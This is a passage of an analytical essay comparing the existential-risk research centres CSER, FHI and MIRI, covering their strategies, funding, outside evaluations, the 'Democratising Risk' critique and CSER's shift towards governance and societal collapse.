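MIRI has also staked its credibility on one forecast. A commenter on its 2024 update worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, real or not, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That is fair, but it doesn't make the strategy any safer. CSER covers many risks, so a mistake about one of them would damage its credibility less.

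CSER's tone towards technologists was much friendlier than MIRI's. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden in 2015 that the right answer was "let's work together to develop this safely", and Rees wanted "more and better-directed technology". Ten years later, MIRI (2025) called the race between AI companies a "suicide race" in its appeal for donations, and repeated its book's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. An AI company's staff would probably find little to work on with an organisation that wants their main project stopped.

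But the two statements are a decade apart, and AI advanced a great deal in between. MIRI was also less confrontational in 2015. In an appeal for donations that summer, Soares (2015) described MIRI as working on technical obstacles to "beneficial smarter-than-human" AI. Even in 2024 MIRI's leaders said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, though they think it is far too early to try.

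MIRI has also adopted something like CSER's strategy of gaining credibility from prominent supporters. For its book, it collected endorsements from a retired three-star general, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and several celebrities. Its staff noticed that people were more receptive when they heard about the danger from sources they already trusted. CSER recruited its advisory board for roughly the same reason.

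A small survey gives some idea of what direct persuasion can do. In March 2026 Soares, now MIRI's president, gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard. Greg Kestin of Harvard then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, but the average rose by only about six percentage points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs.

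People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them, though ten is too few to conclude much from. About 180 people attended, so the comparison leaves out half of them, and those who came had chosen an event with an alarming title. They may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Nobody surveyed them later to see whether the change lasted, and both authors had been on stage. At most, the result suggests that MIRI can make interested newcomers somewhat more worried immediately after an event. CSER has no comparable figures for its seminars, but its plan depended more on what experts and officials did afterwards.

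### What did a university give, and what did it cost?

Oxford gave FHI a respectable place to work on strange ideas. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom compared his colleagues to superheroes whose spandex costumes blended in with the academic gowns. He also called Oxford "the big creaky wheel", and by then the university's slowness was causing FHI trouble.

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI never spent a large part of it, because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped them. FHI could rarely appoint senior people from other disciplines, although it was supposed to be interdisciplinary. One administrator calculated that it took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

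In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and many of its researchers left. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blamed "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but also admitted that FHI had neglected university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. This is FHI's own account, and The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* attributed its explanation of the closure to Bostrom.

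CSER had trouble getting money in the first place. Its famous founders did not bring university funding, and most of its early grants did not cover the administrators it needed. According to CSER's 2016 update, the founders' reputations had helped to win grants, but these were heavily weighted towards philosophy and social science, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected CSER to look for more money for scientists and technologists later. The founders' reputations therefore partly shaped CSER's early research.

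CSER survived when FHI did not because it kept winning grants and Cambridge let it spend them. CSER was recruiting in 2020, when FHI's freeze began, and was still advertising a senior post on AI in January 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. It may also have had more allies, because its joint work with other Cambridge groups built the kind of ties that Sandberg thought FHI should have put more effort into. But FHI also had allies, in the Oxford Martin School and a centre for practical ethics, and still closed, so Cambridge may simply have been an easier host.

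MIRI had no faculty to satisfy, so it could reverse its strategy in 2023 and replace much of its programme. But US charity law limits its political work, and it depends on donors. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) admitted that it did not know whether the people who had funded alignment research would also fund a campaign. A year later it asked for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money. Early in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Moskovitz's gift was more than five times what about 350 other donors had given in the fundraiser, before matching. A few rich donors could matter as much to MIRI's future as the philosophy faculty did to FHI's.

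### What did outside evaluators think?

CSER did badly in the most detailed of these judgements. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) assessed several groups that give great weight to the long-term future. He skimmed the past work of CSER's researchers and classed about five of them as "aligned", meaning roughly that their work was valuable by his own values, and about 14 as "unaligned or unproductive". He was unsure about four others. He also said he would be more excited about the parliamentary group for future generations if its advisers came mostly from FHI instead of CSER.

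Even if all four uncertain cases had been aligned, Sempere would have approved of only nine researchers out of 23. But "unaligned or unproductive" combines two different complaints. A productive researcher on ecosystems might count as unaligned because Sempere cared more about other risks. He was also inconsistent. He praised the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, for working within the "prestigious mainstream" and growing quickly because it did not look specifically for effective altruists, but CSER had also deliberately hired from outside that movement.

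Sempere warned against using his evaluations for real decisions and labelled the CSER section "unmitigated inside view". When a reader asked what this meant, he explained that CSER's leaders presumably thought their work valuable and knew more about it than he did, so he should have averaged their opinion with his own, but hadn't. People connected with FHI and other organisations answered him in the comments, but nobody who identified themselves as CSER staff did. The nearest thing to a reply from CSER is an argument Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh made in 2018, before the review, that studying one kind of risk need not come at the expense of another. That is true of ideas, but a donor with a fixed sum still has to choose which work to fund.

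Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compared AI safety organisations for donors each year, called MIRI's research "a long-shot bet" that its view was correct, and thought MIRI almost irreplaceable if it was. He considered CSER's work "more mainstream". His comparisons dealt only briefly with the risks other than AI that CSER and FHI studied, so they were a poor guide to CSER as a whole. Since both writers made their judgments, FHI has closed and MIRI has given up most of the research Larks described.

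### Where the differences break down

Ó hÉigeartaigh had been FHI's administrator before he became CSER's first executive director, and Sandberg called CSER and FHI "sibling institutes". They released a report on the malicious use of AI in 2018 and jointly advised a United Nations panel on digital cooperation in 2019. In 2021 researchers from both institutes and Sam Hilton of the parliamentary group helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks.

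MIRI was part of the same circle. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. LessWrong, the online forum where MIRI published its 2024 communications strategy, grew out of a blog that FHI helped to start in 2006. CSER was in touch with a group of MIRI supporters in Cambridge in 2016, and one of its first researchers worked on decision theory for advanced AI.

CSER, FHI and MIRI also shared funders. The Future of Life Institute funded research at FHI and a conference at CSER. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CSER more than $200,000 by June 2022, and later provided the matching funds for MIRI's fundraising appeal. A donor choosing between CSER and FHI in 2021 could have rewarded either for some of the same work.

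## Did CSER move from risky technologies to governance and societal collapse?

CSER came to work on a wider range of risks, though it never publicly reversed its strategy as MIRI did in 2023. In 2017 Price told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that CSER focused on "one thing", the new existential risks that new technologies might create. He described "a belt of related things" around that focus, such as the most extreme effects of climate change. He thought nuclear war was a very serious risk but said CSER had not been centrally concerned with it. By 2026 CSER had published a textbook on nuclear weapons and was organising a conference about governance. Luke Kemp, a former CSER researcher, had written a history of societal collapse, meaning the rapid, lasting and widespread loss of a society's institutions, population or complexity.

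CSER was broader than Price made it sound. In the same set of interviews, Rees, who had shaped the centre since 2012, described two kinds of new threat: pressure on the climate and other species from a larger, more demanding population, and new technologies that let a few people do enormous harm. Catherine Rhodes, who managed CSER's academic projects and studied biological risks, thought climate change and overpopulation were probably larger threats than some of the technological ones, but got less attention because they were already under way.

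CSER's projects were also broad from an early stage. In the summer of 2016 it already employed Julius Weitzdörfer, who studied disaster law, and Tatsuya Amano was about to start work on catastrophic environmental risk. Workshops on climate risk indicators and climate-conscious investment were planned for that autumn. Price's "one thing" was closer to the work funded by CSER's largest early grant, from Templeton, which supported five postdocs but not Amano's post.

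### The agenda from 2015 to 2026

Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes CSER's first big project, which Price directed from October 2015 to September 2018 with a grant of $2.74 million. The stated hope was to make it less likely that humanity would be "wiped out by its own technological success". CSER's own page, *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*, describes the project more loosely. It includes climate change and ecological collapse alongside AI and engineered pandemics, and the publications it lists include yearly surveys of emerging threats to wildlife.

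In 2018 Shahar Avin and five co-authors, including Rees and Ó hÉigeartaigh, published a new way of classifying global catastrophes. It was based on three questions, which CSER later presented to the House of Lords committee: which critical system fails, how the damage spreads, and why people fail to stop it. A critical system is one that humanity needs to survive in its present form. Avin and colleagues told the Lords that these systems have seven levels, from the physical conditions for life up to institutions and technologies. The classification therefore covers failing governments as well as failing harvests. Avin was already working on it in 2016, so the idea that did most to widen CSER's agenda dates from the period when the centre focused on risky technologies.

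The second project, *A Science of Global Risk*, ran from December 2019 to November 2022 under Rees, with $1.61 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Its title no longer mentioned technology, and its description called the earlier project a pilot. The plan was to model how risks are connected, design policies with the people who would use them, and find more of those people. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected later grants to bring in more scientists, technologists and experts on governing technology. CSER did hire scientists, but it assigned a geoscientist to study how to communicate risk and a molecular biologist to work on public policy.

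CSER's report from early 2020 includes research on societal collapse. Kemp was building a database called "Rise and Fall", and other researchers had modelled the western Roman Empire with equations linking army size, territory and the debasement of its coins. They found that the best way to prevent decline under Marcus Aurelius would have been to stop debasing the currency and shrink both the army and the empire, which they argued required a high degree of central control. A model of one empire with so few variables is a weak basis for advice to modern states, but it did make collapse part of CSER's ordinary research.

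In 2022 Kemp and several climate scientists published *Climate Endgame*, which argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the worst outcomes of climate change, including worldwide societal collapse and human extinction. They wanted to know how warming might combine with famine, conflict and financial crises. Price had made a similar complaint in 2017, saying that most climate modelling focused on the most likely outcomes.

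Historians and political scientists then led CSER. Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, became director in July 2023 (CSER, 2023). He had run a research programme on planetary threats and was writing a book about how large institutions had predicted and prepared for the end of the world. CSER's news from 2024 includes work on the "polycrisis", in which several crises make one another worse, and on world trade, ecosystem collapse and pandemic preparedness. Connelly stayed for less than two years. His successor, Amadae, studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

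In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp calls large societies held together by domination "Goliaths" and argues that inequality and struggles among their elites weaken them until a shock can bring them down. He thinks many past collapses left ordinary people better off, but that a modern one would be far more dangerous because countries depend on one another and some have nuclear weapons. His suspicion of concentrated power is hard to reconcile with the Roman model's case for central control, but CSER had no official position that required its researchers to agree. The book is also weak evidence about CSER's current plans, because CSER's January 2025 staff list already named Kemp as a former employee, though he remained an affiliate.

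The theme of the 2026 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk was governance. But the organisers invited posters on climate risk, AI and other emerging technologies, nuclear weapons and pandemics, according to *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from C2D3, a Cambridge data science centre. These are mostly the subjects that Price and his colleagues had discussed in 2017. The organisers still covered these hazards, but asked how to govern them.

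### How a poor harvest becomes a famine

Institutions are worth studying because the harm from a hazard usually also depends on how vulnerable people are and how they respond.

Suppose the world grows 100 units of grain. Exporting countries grow 80, eat 60 and sell 20. Importing countries grow 20 and buy 20, so they eat 40. A drought then destroys five units of the exporters' crop. If every country shared the loss in proportion, each would have 5 per cent less grain, and reserves could probably cover the gap. But governments in the exporting countries fear high prices at home, so they ban half of their usual exports, selling only 10 units. They now hold 65 units for people who normally eat 60, while the importers have 30 instead of 40, a cut of 25 per cent. Prices rise in the importing countries, and the poorest families, who spend most of their income on food, can no longer buy enough.

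Under the 2018 classification, food is the critical system, trade spreads the damage, and the export bans are the failure to contain it. Drought-resistant crops would tackle the hazard, but someone who studied only droughts would miss two other remedies. An agreement to share shortages would reduce the importers' loss from ten units to two, even though the drought would be just as bad, and cash payments to poor families would protect many of those still at risk.

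Avin and colleagues applied this reasoning to climate change. They thought it more useful to ask how its effects interact with food shortages and international conflict than to argue over whether heat or rising seas alone would be catastrophic. They also told the Lords that global injustice was a driver of extreme risk, because it worsens hazards such as conflict, makes societies more vulnerable and hinders joint action.

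That is a good argument for treating trade rules and poverty as causes of famine, but it is harder to extend to extinction. The famine in the example could kill millions and still leave most of humanity alive. Institutions also matter for AI, since competition between companies or states might explain why nobody stopped a dangerous system in time. But a more equal society would not necessarily be safer once the system was out of control. Inequality has also preceded long periods without a catastrophe. Anyone who calls it a cause needs to show how much risk it adds, and the classification gives no way to measure that.

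### Cremer and Kemp's attack on the field

Some of the pressure for breadth came from people who thought the field had been badly designed. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer, a researcher at FHI, and Kemp, a researcher at CSER, argued that one set of ideas, which they called the techno-utopian approach, had dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s.

"Democratising Risk" identifies three beliefs in what it calls the "techno-utopian approach" to studying existential risk. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of living beyond present human biology. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible to exist, whoever has it and whenever they live. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever would have the best expected effects on the far future. Together, these beliefs can make an enormous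 number of possible future lives count for more than the people alive now.

Cremer and Kemp thought this had distorted the definition of existential risk. In Bostrom's fuller account, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature it could achieve. A billion years of sustainable and fair living without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. CSER had used Bostrom's general definition in its evidence to the Lords, so Kemp was also criticising his own centre's vocabulary.

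Cremer and Kemp also argued that few people share these values. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men, though this is weak evidence about existential risk researchers, many of whom are not transhumanists. Cremer and Kemp argued that a field making decisions for all of humanity should not rely on a single unusual outlook, but they did not claim that unpopular values must be wrong. They thought relying on one outlook was especially troubling when a few very rich donors pay for so much of the work. Their examples included Tallinn's and Musk's ties to CSER and Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI.

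Finally, they worried that the field could make the world more dangerous. People who believe humanity's whole future is at stake may feel justified in taking exceptional measures, and governments could misuse the same argument.

Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to treat how a catastrophe might happen and what would make the future good as separate questions. They also recommended borrowing newer methods from established risk assessment, recruiting more varied researchers, and using surveys and public deliberation to find out what people want before recommending policies. CSER had already begun some of this. In a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, its researchers had urged the field to stop concentrating on hazards and learn from specialists in disaster preparedness.

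### The replies

Some readers of drafts of *Democratising Risk* told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or at least did not dominate, and that the field already welcomed criticism. Cremer and Kemp had described the approach as an ideal type, a simplified picture that no single writer need match in every detail. That is a reasonable way to discuss a school of thought, but it makes it hard to prove that any particular institution follows the approach. CSER matched the description only in part. Price used Parfit's argument about lost future generations, but Rhodes said in 2017 that she was motivated partly by the suffering of the billions of people who would live through a catastrophe.

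Her answer also supports a second reply, that someone can want to prevent extinction without accepting any of the three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp largely agreed. They accepted that duties between generations could give people with other moral views a reason to care about extinction, but denied that this would commit those people to strong longtermism. If so, much of CSER's practical work could go ahead however the philosophical argument was resolved, since few people need a theory of the far future to favour stopping a deadly pandemic.

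The proposal for more democracy does not easily accommodate future generations, a problem CSER knew well from its work on them. People who do not yet exist cannot answer a survey or join a citizens' assembly, and present voters may give their interests too little weight. Public deliberation would still help expose experts' assumptions, but it would not settle how much the future should count. Researchers also cannot fully separate ethics from the study of risk, because they need some view of what is bad to decide which outcomes to investigate.

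Cremer and Kemp reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication for fear of offending donors, though the two did not know whether the fear was justified. The philosopher William MacAskill, a prominent longtermist, responded by offering to find money for serious criticism of longtermism and effective altruism, but one offer could not show that the fear was unjustified.

CSER was in a somewhat better position than a centre with one dominant donor. The two Templeton grants totalled about $4.35 million, and Templeton was not among the technology fortunes that Cremer and Kemp listed. But other funders also create temptations. The Global Challenges Foundation commissioned the report that urged the field to move beyond hazards. The report also blamed the field's funding and politics for holding it back, concluded that a suitable funder could transform it, and described the foundation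 as being in "a uniquely strong position" to do so.

### Replacement or addition?

The record shows addition, with a real change of emphasis. The table compares the projects CSER listed in 2016 with its more recent work.

| | 2016 | 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | Decision theory for advanced AI; milestones in AI | Governance of advanced AI |
| **Biology** | Biosecurity and the governance of biotechnology | Health security; AI and biological weapons |
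| **Environment** | Environmental catastrophe; climate risk indicators | Governing climate risk; law and ecosystem collapse |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Support for one fellowship application | A textbook and open course |
| **Society** | Disaster law; population ethics; the culture of science | Systemic risk; global justice; polycrisis |

Every version of CSER's purpose includes technology. CSER's *Our Mission* still starts with the extreme risks of future technologies and humanity's effects on the planet. The nuclear work also includes AI. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae warned that leaders with perhaps 15 minutes to decide might defer to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation.

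Biosecurity has also remained part of CSER's work. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists Charlotte Hammer as an assistant professor specialising in health security. In March 2026 CSER's homepage carried an item on how AI might help people acquire biological weapons, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

The AI work changed more. When Connelly arrived, CSER (2023) said that Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former interim director, would focus more on AI governance and safety. He now directs a programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI that CSER shares with the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. Yang Liu, who had worked on decision theory for AI, and John Burden, a computer scientist who joined in 2020 to study the risks of general AI, had both left CSER's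 staff by January 2025. Avin was still there in 2026, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* lists the post as assistant research professor. So CSER remained interested in AI but seems to have done less technical research on it in-house.

Some of that was a division of labour. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh already expected further AI safety projects to go to the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. With an AI centre nearby, CSER had less reason to become one itself. High turnover also mattered, because when specialists on short contracts leave, the agenda partly depends on who replaces them. Besides Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, eight researchers were working at CSER or about to start in the summer of 2016. Only two of the eight, Avin and SJ Beard, were still full-time staff in January 2025.

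Breadth let CSER study questions that a narrower centre would have missed, such as how an AI system might make a nuclear crisis worse, or why a pandemic in one country becomes a disaster everywhere. Its general advice on resilience was also easier for governments to use than a forecast about one technology. But the founders had justified CSER partly by saying that its subjects were neglected, and many economists and historians already studied famine, inequality and the fall of empires. CSER's best answer is that few of them studied the most extreme cases. Kemp and his co-authors made a similar argument about research on climate change.

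The objection that breadth dilutes work on extinction is therefore more about how thinly CSER spread its staff than about whether it abandoned that work. In January 2025 CSER had nine senior and junior research associates, and the website menu on its *Events* page listed seven research areas, two of them named after the Templeton projects. Only a few people at CSER worked mainly on AI, which would have mattered to a donor who thought AI by far the most likely cause of extinction. A donor more worried about how several lesser disasters might combine would have found an unusually broad team, but with perhaps one or two specialists on each part of the problem.
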